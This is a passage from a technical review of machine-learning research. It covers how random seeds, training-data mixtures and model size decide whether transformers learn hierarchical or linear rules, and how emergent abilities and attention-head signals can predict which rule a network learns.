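Centre-embedded sentences can't appear among the training questions, because they would reveal which rule is right. But half of the training set is statements that the network only has to copy, and these can have any structure. When Qin and colleagues removed the copied statements or kept only right-branching ones, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When the only statements to copy were centre-embedded, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

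Training on copying can affect how the network forms questions because it learns to predict every word, including those of the statement it will copy. In a right-branching sentence, the nearest noun is usually enough to predict the form of the next verb. In a centre-embedded one, the network has to connect the main verb to a subject separated from it by a clause that may contain another noun. A network that tracks this connection has most of what it needs to find the right auxiliary for a question. The same kind of hint led the 2018 recurrent networks to give more hierarchical answers.

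Qin and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of statement, with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements in every training set.

| Copied statements | Outcome on the OOD questions |
|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Most runs follow the hierarchical rule |
| 1% right-branching | Clearly fewer runs do |
| 10% right-branching | Steady runs split between 0 and 100%; others swing |
| 99% right-branching | Runs consistently score 0%, following the linear rule |
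| All right-branching | About 25%, which is the score for guessing among four auxiliaries |

The mix of copied statements determines which outcomes are likely, even though none of these training sets contains a question that favours either rule. One percent is only 500 statements. The seed matters most in the middle of the range, where the data push training towards both rules, and little near the ends.

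With no centre-embedded statements, the networks followed neither rule, so the last row doesn't fit the simple account that plain data lead to the linear rule. Training on 500 centre-embedded statements was enough to make them follow the linear rule consistently. McCoy and colleagues originally included the copying task for a related reason. Without it, the training data would be consistent with subjects never having relative clauses, and a network would have no basis for answering the test questions.

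Another possible explanation for the main result is that copying centre-embedded sentences simply makes the OOD test more familiar, since all its questions are centre-embedded. Tense inflection is a better check because its training set can include both sentence types without revealing the rule, and its OOD test also contains both. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most runs scored below chance on right-branching test sentences and near chance on centre-embedded ones. At 50%, most runs succeeded on both types. They improved on right-branching sentences despite seeing fewer of them in training, so familiarity with the test's sentence type can't be the whole explanation.

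The 2020 experiments with recurrent networks contain a similar case. Networks trained only on ambiguous tense inflection had a median OOD accuracy of 4%. When they also learned question formation from unambiguous data, and the tense sentences contained auxiliaries, the median rose to 99%. The experimenters doubted that the networks had transferred a general preference for hierarchy, because the question data happened to include sentences such as "my zebras by the yak do read", which show that a verb agrees with its subject and not the nearest noun.

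### How many kinds of sentence

The number of different sentence structures matters separately from their type. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" share no words but have the same syntax tree, the diagram of how words group into phrases. Qin and colleagues measured a training set's diversity by counting its distinct trees. They kept the training set at 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements and changed only the number of distinct trees among the statements.

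| Distinct trees in the copied statements | Training | OOD answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | steady | no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | swings | differ between runs |
| 50 or more | steady | hierarchical rule |

Networks in the first group memorized particular structures. When all the statements shared a single tree, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one, but their accuracy fell toward 25% as the test sentences' structures became less similar to it. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on similarity, which suggests that the networks had begun to extend the rule to new structures.

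Qin and colleagues found the same pattern when the data favoured the linear rule. They used the mixture with 99% right-branching statements and varied the number of trees in the remaining 1%. With few trees the networks memorized, with more they became unstable, and with many they settled on the linear rule. The diversity of trees therefore affected whether a run found a general rule, and the mix of sentence types affected which rule it found.

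The claim that steady runs always end at 0 or 100% holds when the training statements have many different structures, as in the original data. But with only a few trees, a run can be steady without following either rule across the whole test.

### One rule or a mixture

The steady question-formation runs are the clearest evidence so far that runs can split into distinct rules. Their scores lie at the extremes, and each extreme is the score a run would get by following one of the two rules on every test sentence. A result from Ahuja and colleagues fits this pattern. In a version of language modelling that counts errors only on the output sentence, their five 12-layer runs averaged 60% on OOD questions. Three were perfect, so the other two must have scored close to zero.

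But the split is clear only among the stable runs. Qin and colleagues say that OOD accuracy is clearly bimodal once the unstable runs are excluded. Most runs with intermediate scores are unstable, so excluding them removes much of the middle of the distribution. The unstable runs matter just as much to someone who trains one network and uses it, and they follow neither rule consistently when training stops.

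Ahuja and colleagues suggest that intermediate scores could reflect two competing computations whose balance shifts during training. They took a network after 15,000 steps, when its OOD accuracy was 30%, and searched for attention heads they could switch off without changing any weights. Leaving one set of heads on gave 100% OOD accuracy, and leaving another set on gave 0% while ID accuracy stayed at 100%. They could find both kinds of subnetwork through most of training, even after the full network's answers had moved toward the hierarchical rule.

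This evidence is only suggestive. The search for the hierarchical subnetwork used 100 examples from the OOD test, so it shows that some of the heads can produce the rule but doesn't show how much the full network relies on them. The same search found nothing in networks with random weights, which counts against the idea that the search itself created the rules. But it also found neither rule in networks with one head per layer, although these networks averaged about 70% on the OOD test.

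### Why BERT's scores look different

The 100 copies of BERT show no such split on misleading lexical overlap pairs. Averaging over several constructions can't be the main reason, because their scores were also spread out on single constructions, and none came near 100% on swapped subjects and objects. Averaging could still hide a split, since a copy that was perfect on two of five constructions and failed on the other three would score 40%.

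The difference in training length is a more promising explanation. BERT trained for three epochs, compared with 24 for the small transformers, and the fluctuations in HANS accuracy that Zhou and colleagues recorded resemble those of the unstable runs. The copies may therefore lie in the middle of the horseshoe. Measuring total variation on HANS for many copies would test this, and the explanation would fail if the steadiest copies also had intermediate scores.

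The data also differ. In the grammar tasks, both rules fit every training example, while in MNLI a few pairs contradict the word-overlap shortcut, and their effect may vary from run to run. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, runs were also most unstable when the training data mixed conflicting evidence, although that evidence was only indirect.

On HANS, runs could also differ only by degree, which the grammar tasks mostly rule out. HANS sentences from one template are so alike that a small difference in how strongly two runs weigh word overlap could change the answers on hundreds of pairs, even if the runs don't follow distinct rules. All these explanations could be true at the same time, and the existing experiments don't separate them.

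### Adding a few examples to natural data

The mixtures of copied statements changed the odds without ever showing the network the right answer to a question on which the rules differ. Examples that include such answers have a much stronger effect. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 of them to the 100,000 original training examples, the networks generalized perfectly after a few thousand steps, and their accuracy did not swing. The team searched through 128 settings of the pruning method and found no linear subnetwork. When the added examples instead favoured the linear rule, they couldn't find the hierarchical subnetwork.

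The closest test with natural language comes from Min and colleagues, who added sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects to MNLI. This nearly removed the effect of the seed on HANS pairs of that kind. With 405 or more added pairs, the average accuracy of the 15 runs was 1.00 to two decimal places, or at least 99.5%. Their shortfalls from 100% therefore add up to at most 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 percentage points, so even the worst run must have scored at least 92.5%.

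For other constructions, we can't tell from the averages whether the runs became more alike. Accuracy on misleading pairs with conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", rose from 45 to 81%. That average could come from 15 similar runs, or from 12 runs near 100% and three near zero. The 53% average on swapped subjects and objects with only 101 added pairs is ambiguous in the same way.

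With the largest set of added pairs, accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 28 to 73%, but accuracy on lexical overlap pairs where "entailment" is the right answer fell from 96 to 77%. The average of the two rose from 62 to 75%. Some of the improvement on misleading pairs therefore came from a general shift toward answering "non-entailment". A control with scrambled sentences and random labels did not reliably raise HANS scores, so the grammatical content of the added pairs mattered. But except on the swapped pairs themselves, the retrained networks were still far from applying English grammar consistently.

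## Does the split change smoothly with model size?

The training data affect what share of runs settle on each rule, and network size might too. This possibility bears on a long dispute about language models. A model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but on some tests small models score near zero and somewhat larger ones suddenly do well, a pattern called emergence. Some researchers think a new ability becomes available at a particular size, while others attribute the jump to scoring methods that give no credit for nearly right answers. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, later revised as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation based on random seeds.

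### How a gradual change can look like a jump

Zhao and colleagues claim that at some sizes the runs fall into two groups, one that has the ability and one that lacks it. As networks grow, the chance of landing in the first group rises gradually. If a share *p* of the runs succeed, then

mean score = p · (mean of successful runs) + (1 − p) · (mean of failing runs).

Suppose successful runs score 80% and failing runs score 0%. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the mean from 24% to 48%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 80% because most runs now succeed.

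People who train large models can rarely afford more than one run at each size, so they see neither of these figures. In the example, an experimenter who trains one network at each of the two sizes has a 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% chance of seeing the score jump from 0 to 80%, which could look like emergence. The same shift in *p* also gives a 12% chance of seeing the score fall from 80% to 0 and a 46% chance of seeing no change.

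Zhao and colleagues found such differences on a counting task, training 250 seeds at each size. They plotted accuracy against size for each seed and picked out the most abrupt curve, which jumped between two neighbouring sizes, and the straightest, which rose steadily. But as they note, a seed's initial weights at one size have no meaningful relation to its initial weights at another, so each curve is a series of separate random draws. The two curves are also the extremes of 250, so they show that chance can produce such curves but not how often.

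### Adding numbers longer than any in training

The main experiment used small transformers that learned addition from scratch. Each network writes the answer starting from the last digit, so for 34 + 28 it writes 2 and then 6. A label next to each digit marks its position. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so the test was out-of-distribution. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

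Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each size, varying the depth from 1 to 12 layers in one set of networks and the width from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer in another. They trained every network until it converged on the training lengths. They tested each network on 64,000 sums, so the random choice of sums could change its measured accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point.

Every run failed at the smallest sizes. Once the networks had three layers, or two heads per layer, some runs were highly successful while others still failed. The share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) then grew gradually with size, as did their average score. The most common score, however, jumped at a larger size, when successful runs began to outnumber failing ones.

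To compare whole distributions, they used the Wasserstein-2 distance. For two sets of *n* runs, one sorts each set by score, pairs the runs of equal rank, and computes

W₂ = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the scores of the *i*-th pair. They measured how far the distribution at each size was from that of the largest network. The distance dropped sharply when the second group appeared and changed more gradually afterwards.

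The measure is unlikely to have caused the sharp drop. If both distributions consist of the same two tight groups, 80 points apart, the distance is 80·√(q − p), where *p* is the share of successes at a given size and *q* the share at the largest size. With q = 0.9, raising *p* from 0 to 0.3 lowers the distance from 76 to 62, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the distance to 44. The distance changes least with the first successes, so a sharp early drop suggests that a sizeable share of runs succeeded as soon as any did.

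Zhao and colleagues interpret the smallest model size at which runs split into two groups as the minimum capacity for the task. Someone who trained only one network at each size would probably overestimate this threshold, because most runs still fail just above it.

The results therefore support smooth change only above the threshold. The experimenters list the step from two layers to three as an exception to the gradual trend. Even above the threshold, the evidence for smoothness is fairly coarse. With 200 runs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way on a success rate near 50%, and about ten on the difference between two neighbouring sizes, so a moderate jump between, say, six and eight layers would be hard to tell from a gradual rise.

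### When a wider network succeeds less often

In the counting task, the network receives two numbers and must write every number from the first to the second. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. Networks with one layer were nearly perfect at length 30 but all failed at length 60, however wide they were. The threshold for success at length 60 can't be stated as a total number of weights, because adding width never made up for the missing layer.

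Deeper networks did better, as they had on addition. But when the team held the depth at four layers and increased the width, the share of successful runs (here, those scoring above 50%) fell before it rose again. The average score of the successful runs kept improving.

The mixture formula shows how mean accuracy can fall with model size while the successful runs improve. In a hypothetical example, if *p* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the successful runs improve from 70% to 85%, and the failing runs score zero, the mean drops from 56% to 42.5%. An experimenter who saw only the mean would conclude that larger networks count worse, although the larger networks that learned to count do it better.

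In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) reported that depth changes the chance of success and width improves the successful runs. The counting results don't fit this division, because width also changed the chance of success.

### Do the two groups depend on the scoring?

Requiring the whole answer to be right can exaggerate small differences. If a network gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 13% of the time. With probability 0.99, it does so 67% of the time. A small, continuous improvement in accuracy per digit then looks like a sudden jump, and small differences between runs can become large.

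Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous measures. One takes the lowest probability that the network gives to any correct symbol in an answer and averages it over all test answers:

(1/|X|) Σₓ minᵢ P(xᵢ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁),

where *X* is the set of test sequences and xᵢ is the *i*-th symbol of a sequence. They used the lowest probability because errors are rare, so an average over all the symbols would hide them. The two groups remained, most clearly in addition. In counting, the failing group was more spread out. Even at the depth with the strongest split, where about 25% of runs failed, they formed a broad bump on a long tail.

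Probabilities are still limited to between 0 and 1, so runs can pile up at both ends even if the underlying differences are gradual. The loss is a better check because it has no upper limit. The losses also formed clusters, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the split.

### Larger networks and the choice between rules

Runs that fail at long addition lack an ability and may go wrong in different ways, whereas in question formation both groups of runs follow a definite rule. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds for each setting of that task for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues had. The mix of copied statements again affected how likely a run was to learn the linear rule rather than the hierarchical one. Zhao and colleagues then fixed the mix at 90% centre-embedded statements and varied the model's depth.

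With three layers, scores on out-of-distribution questions formed a single group around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test confirmed the split, which also appeared in the loss.

The mixture formula doesn't describe this change well, because the three-layer networks were not a mixture of the two groups that appeared later. Added depth made each run more consistent but increased the differences between runs. A user who trained one six-layer network would probably get a better result than with three layers, but would also risk a complete failure, which almost never happened with the smaller networks.

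Zhao and colleagues suggest that three layers are too few for a network to learn either rule systematically. Alternatively, the smaller networks' accuracy may not have stabilized. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, intermediate scores came mostly from runs whose accuracy was still fluctuating. The final scores of the three-layer runs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

There is also less reason to expect a steady trend when runs differ in which rule they learn. A bigger network has more capacity, which should generally help it learn a difficult skill, but if a network is already large enough to follow either rule, extra capacity doesn't obviously favour one of them. Murty and colleagues found that the trend can reverse. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on question formation and tense inflection, and on both tasks the share of runs that ever passed 80% was highest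 at an intermediate depth and low at both ends. They suggest that earlier experiments failed partly because the networks had either one to three layers or twelve.

The depth at which the decline begins probably depends on the details of training, since some of Ahuja and colleagues' 12-layer runs were perfect. Still, Murty and colleagues' deeper networks did worse than the trend from three to six layers would predict. The study had only ten runs per depth, but the pattern appeared on both tasks.

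### The Qwen experiment

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of English news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

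When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into low-scoring and high-scoring groups, while the larger model succeeded consistently. Further clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy, both among the low-scoring small models trained on 5% MMLU and among the larger models. Training loss, however, formed a single smooth group across 80 seeds.

This agrees with the results on small transformers, but there are several reasons for caution:

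- All runs of one size shared every pretrained weight outside the replaced layers. The experiment therefore measures how reliably a damaged model recovers an ability, which may differ from how often independent pretraining produces it.
- The team trained the smaller model for two epochs and the larger one for five, so that both would converge. The comparison mixes the effect of size with that of longer training.
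- MMLU questions were part of the training mixture, so the exam was much closer to an ID test than HANS or the 40-digit sums were. The experimenters also didn't match the runs for accuracy on familiar data, so a low score may mark a worse model and not one that is equally good but generalizes differently.

Doing well on MMLU requires knowing the subjects and answering in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden jumps to the format, which is a narrow skill. A run that fails to learn the format is missing a skill, whereas a linear run in question formation has learned a different rule that also fits the training data.

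### Models pretrained from scratch

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten independent pretraining runs at each size, so the runs shared no weights. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete a repeated string of digits, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million weights. On a harder test, choosing which of two named people should come next in a sentence, most runs still failed at around 124 million weights.

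Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate were 75%, all ten runs would still succeed about one time in 18. The main analysis also uses a single prompt for each ability. Baherwani and colleagues chose this because the same model learns different examples of a task at different times.

Their most useful result concerns timing. The model's probability of giving the right answer stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly, at a step that varied from seed to seed. Larger models got there earlier on average. This suggests a simple reason why *p* might change smoothly. If each run acquires the ability at a random time, *p* is the chance that this time comes before training stops. Suppose that the ability is equally likely to appear at any step, so that

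p = 1 − e^(−T/m),

where *T* is the length of training and *m* is the average waiting time. If a larger size cuts *m* from 2T to T and then to T/2, *p* rises from 39% to 63% to 86%. Each run still changes suddenly. The formula is only an illustration, but it implies that a success rate always belongs to a size and a training length together. Some of the runs that Baherwani and colleagues recorded as failures might have succeeded with more training.

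To find out what changes inside a model at the jump, they also took each attention head's attention pattern, the weights that determine which earlier words the head draws on, from just after the jump and inserted it into the model from just before. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. They chose these heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery would be somewhat smaller on a new one. The result still suggests that the earlier model already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns.

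### Predicting a size that nobody has trained

If finding the right attention pattern is the obstacle, larger models may succeed more often because they have more heads searching for it. Baherwani and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis. If each of *H* heads had an independent chance *c* of finding the pattern, the success rate would be

p = 1 − (1 − c)ᴴ.

With *c* = 0.1, *p* would be 10% for one head, 34% for four, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. One could estimate *c* from small networks and predict *p* for larger ones. Evidence from an artificial task partly supports this idea.

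In that task, the answer depends on a few relevant switches among many, and flipping any one of them reverses it. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, trained 50 networks for each combination of width and number of examples, and found that wider networks succeeded more often. They also proved a limit on luck. For some choice of *k* relevant switches out of *n*, the chance that training has picked up any trace of the right answer is at most

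2rT / (τ² · C(n, k)),

where *r* is the number of weights, *T* the number of steps, τ the size of the errors in the gradient (the slope of the loss), and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose *k* switches from *n*. Doubling the number of weights doubles this ceiling. But the theorem assumes worst-case errors in the gradient, and a ceiling doesn't say how often runs actually succeed.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found evidence against random search on the same kind of task, with fresh examples at every step. If each neuron searched independently, a network with 100 times as many neurons should learn about 100 times faster. They trained over 1,000 networks in each setting and found no such speed-up. Extra width mainly reduced the number of unusually slow runs. That would still raise the share of runs that learn the task in time, but not along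 the curve that independent search predicts.

Neither account predicts that success on the counting task falls as width increases. Adding layers can also reduce success. Baherwani and colleagues trained networks on a task in which each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits. A one-layer network reliably solved it, but networks with eight or twelve layers did not within 10,000 steps.

Zhao and colleagues did not fit a curve to the results from their smaller networks and test it on a larger one. Their results support interpolating between two sizes above the threshold when all else is equal, at least on tasks like long addition. They give much less support for extrapolating to larger sizes, and none for predicting where the threshold lies. If all 200 runs fail at one size, the success rate at that size is almost certainly below about 1.5%, but we can't infer from this whether runs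 at the next size up will split into two groups.

*PolyPythias* (2025) fits a statistical model to the training histories of all seeds at one small size and uses it to summarize the histories of larger models. It then tries to predict each larger run's performance from these summaries, and reports that underperforming runs are predictable across sizes. But the method needs the larger run's own training history, so it can flag a bad run only after someone has trained it.

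## Can one tell which rule a network has learned before it meets new data?

A success rate describes a population of runs. Someone who has trained one network wants to know which group that network belongs to, and the success rate helps only a little. If a share *p* of runs follow one rule and the rest follow another, the best guess is the more common rule, which is right with probability

max(p, 1 − p).

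If 60% of runs learn one rule and 40% learn the other, always guessing the more common rule is right 60% of the time. Doing better requires a signal that differs between runs in the same population and is available before anyone tests the network on unfamiliar inputs.

### Shifting the odds for a population

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 small transformers on the parentheses task, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten example orders. The training strings fit both the equal-numbers rule and the nesting rule. As before, OOD accuracy means agreement with the nesting rule, so a network that counts scores 0%. Most of the 100 networks learned to count, some learned to check nesting, and the mean OOD accuracy was 31%.

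They then added training strings that both rules label false. One set consisted of "almost nested" strings, which are properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))". With these in the training data, all 100 networks learned to count, and mean OOD accuracy fell to 0.4%. The other set consisted of "almost equal" strings, in which the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two and the running difference is mostly negative. These raised the mean to 49.7%.

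Wang and Murfet chose the strings using the local learning coefficient, which measures roughly how tightly the loss confines the weights around a solution. The theory they rely on predicts that, among solutions with the same loss, those with a lower coefficient are more likely. As planned, the almost-nested strings raised the coefficient of networks that check nesting and barely changed that of networks that count. The almost-equal strings should have raised the coefficient of the counting networks, but they lowered it for all networks, and most for those that check nesting. The split between the two kinds of network still moved in the intended direction, but for a different reason.

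A forecast for the population of networks also holds for every run on the almost-nested strings. But on the almost-equal strings the mean is near the middle, and one cannot tell from the training data how any particular network will generalize.

### 270 networks with the same ID score

Li and colleagues looked inside individual networks for signals of which rule each had learned. Their 270 transformers had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. For each of these 18 configurations, they combined five seeds for the initial weights with three for the order of the examples. Each network trained on 200,000 different strings, five times each, and reached at least 99% accuracy on ID validation strings.

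The researchers then mapped the networks by how similar their answers to 1,000 separating strings were, and found three clusters. One contains networks that count, and another contains networks that lean towards nesting. Networks in the third answer "true" exactly when the string starts with an opening parenthesis. These networks score about 55% because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing one.

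No network follows this first-symbol rule on familiar strings. The rule classifies every true string correctly but only about half of the false ones, so it would score about 75% on the ID test. The same weights therefore produce different rules on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training and is no longer needed. They propose that the rest of the network suppresses the circuit on ID strings, but that it still determines the answer on OOD strings. Two observations support this. The first-symbol rule occurs only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay (18 of 30), and weight decay tends to remove parts that no longer lower the loss. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also passed through a stage at which their OOD accuracy matched that rule. But the researchers saved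 only five checkpoints per run and did not locate the circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

The table shows how the networks divide by depth, with 90 networks in each row.

| Layers | Count perfectly (0% OOD) | First-symbol rule | At least 90% OOD | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 72 |

Li and colleagues read the clusters as evidence that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. This fits the one-layer networks well, but about 130 of the 180 deeper networks scored between 10 and 90%, and only three of the 270 networks rejected every separating string. With 1,000 test strings, chance moves a score by only a point or two, so it can't explain these intermediate scores. Many of these networks lean towards nesting without following it consistently. A predictor described below as correctly identifying nesting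 has therefore often identified a tendency towards it.

### What the settings and seeds decide

Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. One-layer networks never learned nesting, two-layer networks mostly leaned towards it, and three-layer networks varied the most. The number of heads per layer made no detectable difference. Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. If weight decay favours simpler rules, as many researchers assume, which rule is simpler must depend on depth.

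In the 100 copies of BERT, the initial weights and the order of the examples changed together. Li and colleagues' experiment also varied each one separately and found that they had similar effects. Either change often shifted OOD accuracy by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90 points.

Changing the architecture can make the seed much less important. The researchers also trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that update a memory with each symbol. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), an early workshop version of this work, reported that the LSTMs consistently learned the nesting rule. The later paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that every LSTM scored above 60% on the separating strings, so none of them relied on counting. About a quarter of the transformers scored exactly 0% on the same strings.

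An LSTM's memory changes with each symbol, so it is well suited to keeping a running count of opening minus closing parentheses. This may be why LSTMs tend to learn the nesting rule here. The LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 weights against 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers, so architecture wasn't the only difference. The tendency also isn't general, since the recurrent networks that McCoy and colleagues trained on tense inflection almost always followed the linear rule.

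### Attention heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues examined a transformer's attention on ID strings to predict what it would do with a separating string. The networks give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so the researchers looked at the attention weight a(j) that each head assigns from this marker to the symbol at position *j*.

Position *j* is a violation if the string has more closing than opening parentheses up to that point, that is, if o(j) < c(j). In "()))" the running difference is 1, 0, −1, −2, so the third and fourth positions are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold *t* separates the two kinds of position, so that either

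a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j), or a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j).

For example, a head with weights 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30 on the four symbols of "()))" tracks violations, because any threshold between 0.10 and 0.30 separates the first two positions from the last two. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

On ID data, all these strings are false under both rules, because nested strings contain no violations and every other ID string has unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network that only counts doesn't need to distinguish violations from other positions, so a hierarchical head is a plausible sign that the network checks nesting. But ID data alone can't show that the network uses the head to do so.

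Nearly all hierarchical heads belong to one of two types:

- A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations.
- A sign-matching head depends on the end of the string. If the last position is a violation, it favours violations, and otherwise it favours the other positions.

Among networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. No network had a hierarchical head in its first layer, so the one-layer networks, which never learned nesting, had none.

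### How well the heads predict nesting

Having at least one hierarchical head on ID data is a good sign that a network is nesting, which Li and colleagues defined as scoring above 50% on the separating strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% were nesting. But only 68% of the nesting networks had one, so the test missed the other 32%. The 96% is partly due to the two-layer networks, which mostly leaned towards nesting anyway.

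A fairer test compares how well the heads and other information predict the rule learned by networks that played no part in building the predictor. The researchers compared three predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where 0.5 is no better than chance. One used only the network's settings (depth, width and weight decay), and another checked for a hierarchical head. The third used five simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the weight on the last tenth of the string, none of which depends on the idea of a violation.

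| Predictor | Random selection of new networks | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

In the middle column, the predictors learned from 150 networks and ranked the other 120. The predictor that used only the settings did best, because depth and weight decay largely determine the odds. All three predictors also benefited from the one-layer networks, which are easy to rule out.

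The last column is closer to predicting a single run. The 30 networks in each test shared the same depth and weight decay, so their settings differed only in width, which has no effect, and predictions from the settings had to score near chance. The 0.73 for the hierarchical head therefore reflects information about the individual run. Given one nesting network and one other network trained in the same way, it picks out the nesting one roughly three times in four. The figure is an average over only six combinations, because in the other three either all the networks were nesting or none were.

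The attention statistics did as well as the hierarchical head, though nobody had a theory of why they should work. Understanding nesting gave the researchers a simple, interpretable signal but did not make the predictions more accurate.

### Flattening the attention

The natural explanation is that a network uses its hierarchical heads to check nesting. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions. Wen and colleagues had shown that a transformer can in principle still check nesting under this restriction.

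Flattening the attention lowered OOD accuracy in networks with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if these heads help to check nesting. But it made networks with sign-matching heads follow the nesting rule more closely, raising their OOD accuracy, even though these heads are just as good a sign that a network leans towards nesting. Ablating single heads had similar but smaller effects, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

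The definition of a sign-matching head may explain why. A separating string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore favours positions that aren't violations and gives little weight to evidence that the string isn't nested. This account is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They suggest these heads are either a side effect of learning nesting or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They doubt the heads are vestigial, because weight decay made them more common.

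The reversal depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the separating strings. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on ID strings switch to favouring violations on OOD strings. When the heads were sorted by their ID behaviour instead, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. So someone with only ID data could not have told which heads were harmful.

The effect of ablation on ID accuracy was also a poor guide to its effect on OOD accuracy. Across the networks, the correlation between the two was only 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variance in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that a network has backup parts that compensate for the loss on ID strings but become unreliable on others. If that is right, an experimenter who disables a part and sees no change on familiar inputs has learned little about whether that part matters on unfamiliar ones.

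They conclude that a pattern can predict a network's behaviour without causing it. They compare this to genetics, where studies link red hair to painkiller tolerance. A doctor could use hair colour to help predict a patient's response, although the hair itself doesn't affect it. This reasoning is sound for prediction, but it could mislead anyone who wants to change the network. Strengthening the sign-matching heads to get more nesting would probably produce less.

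### A second population

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 transformers trained on question formation, following the procedure of Qin and colleagues. The networks had six layers and about 19 million weights, differed essentially only in their seeds, and all reached perfect in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The signal was an attention head in one of the first three layers that, just before the network writes the question, gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main verb's auxiliary on at least 80% of ID sentences.

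Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and 76% of those (about 45) followed the hierarchical rule. The head was present in 85% of all hierarchical networks, which implies that about 53 of the 79 (67%) were hierarchical. Guessing "hierarchical" every time would therefore be right for about 53 networks, while predicting from whether the head is present would be right for about 57. On held-out networks, the AUROC for predicting the hierarchical cluster was 0.76.

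The definition of the signal may explain why the gain is so small. In every ID question, the main verb's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in the sentence, so a head that finds the first auxiliary, as the linear rule requires, would also meet the definition. The researchers call a head that meets the definition a main-auxiliary-detecting head, but ID sentences can't show whether the head detects the main auxiliary or the first one.

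Ablating these heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and left ID accuracy at 100%. The heads predict the rule to some extent but do not seem necessary for it. The reversal on the parentheses task did not recur, and Li and colleagues treat it as proof that such a case can exist, not as a general result.

### Small differences in ID accuracy

The simplest signal to check is the ID score itself, because runs described as equally accurate usually differ slightly. It doesn't help with the question-formation networks, which all scored 100%, and barely helps with the parentheses networks. But among the 100 copies of BERT, the smaller cluster averaged half a point lower on MNLI than the larger one.

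If the scores follow bell curves, a cut-off halfway between the two means would flag about 20 of the 100 copies, and only about 11 of these would belong to the smaller cluster. The means differ by only about 49 of the 9,815 test pairs, and one would have to train many copies first to tell that a score is suspiciously low. A copy's cluster also only partly determines how well it does on HANS.

### The loss surface early in training

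A network's position on the loss surface is a more direct signal, and measuring it requires only the training data. Because some runs stay trapped in their cluster, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* suggests predicting a network's final strategy from an early checkpoint. It leaves this to future work and does not measure how accurate such predictions would be.

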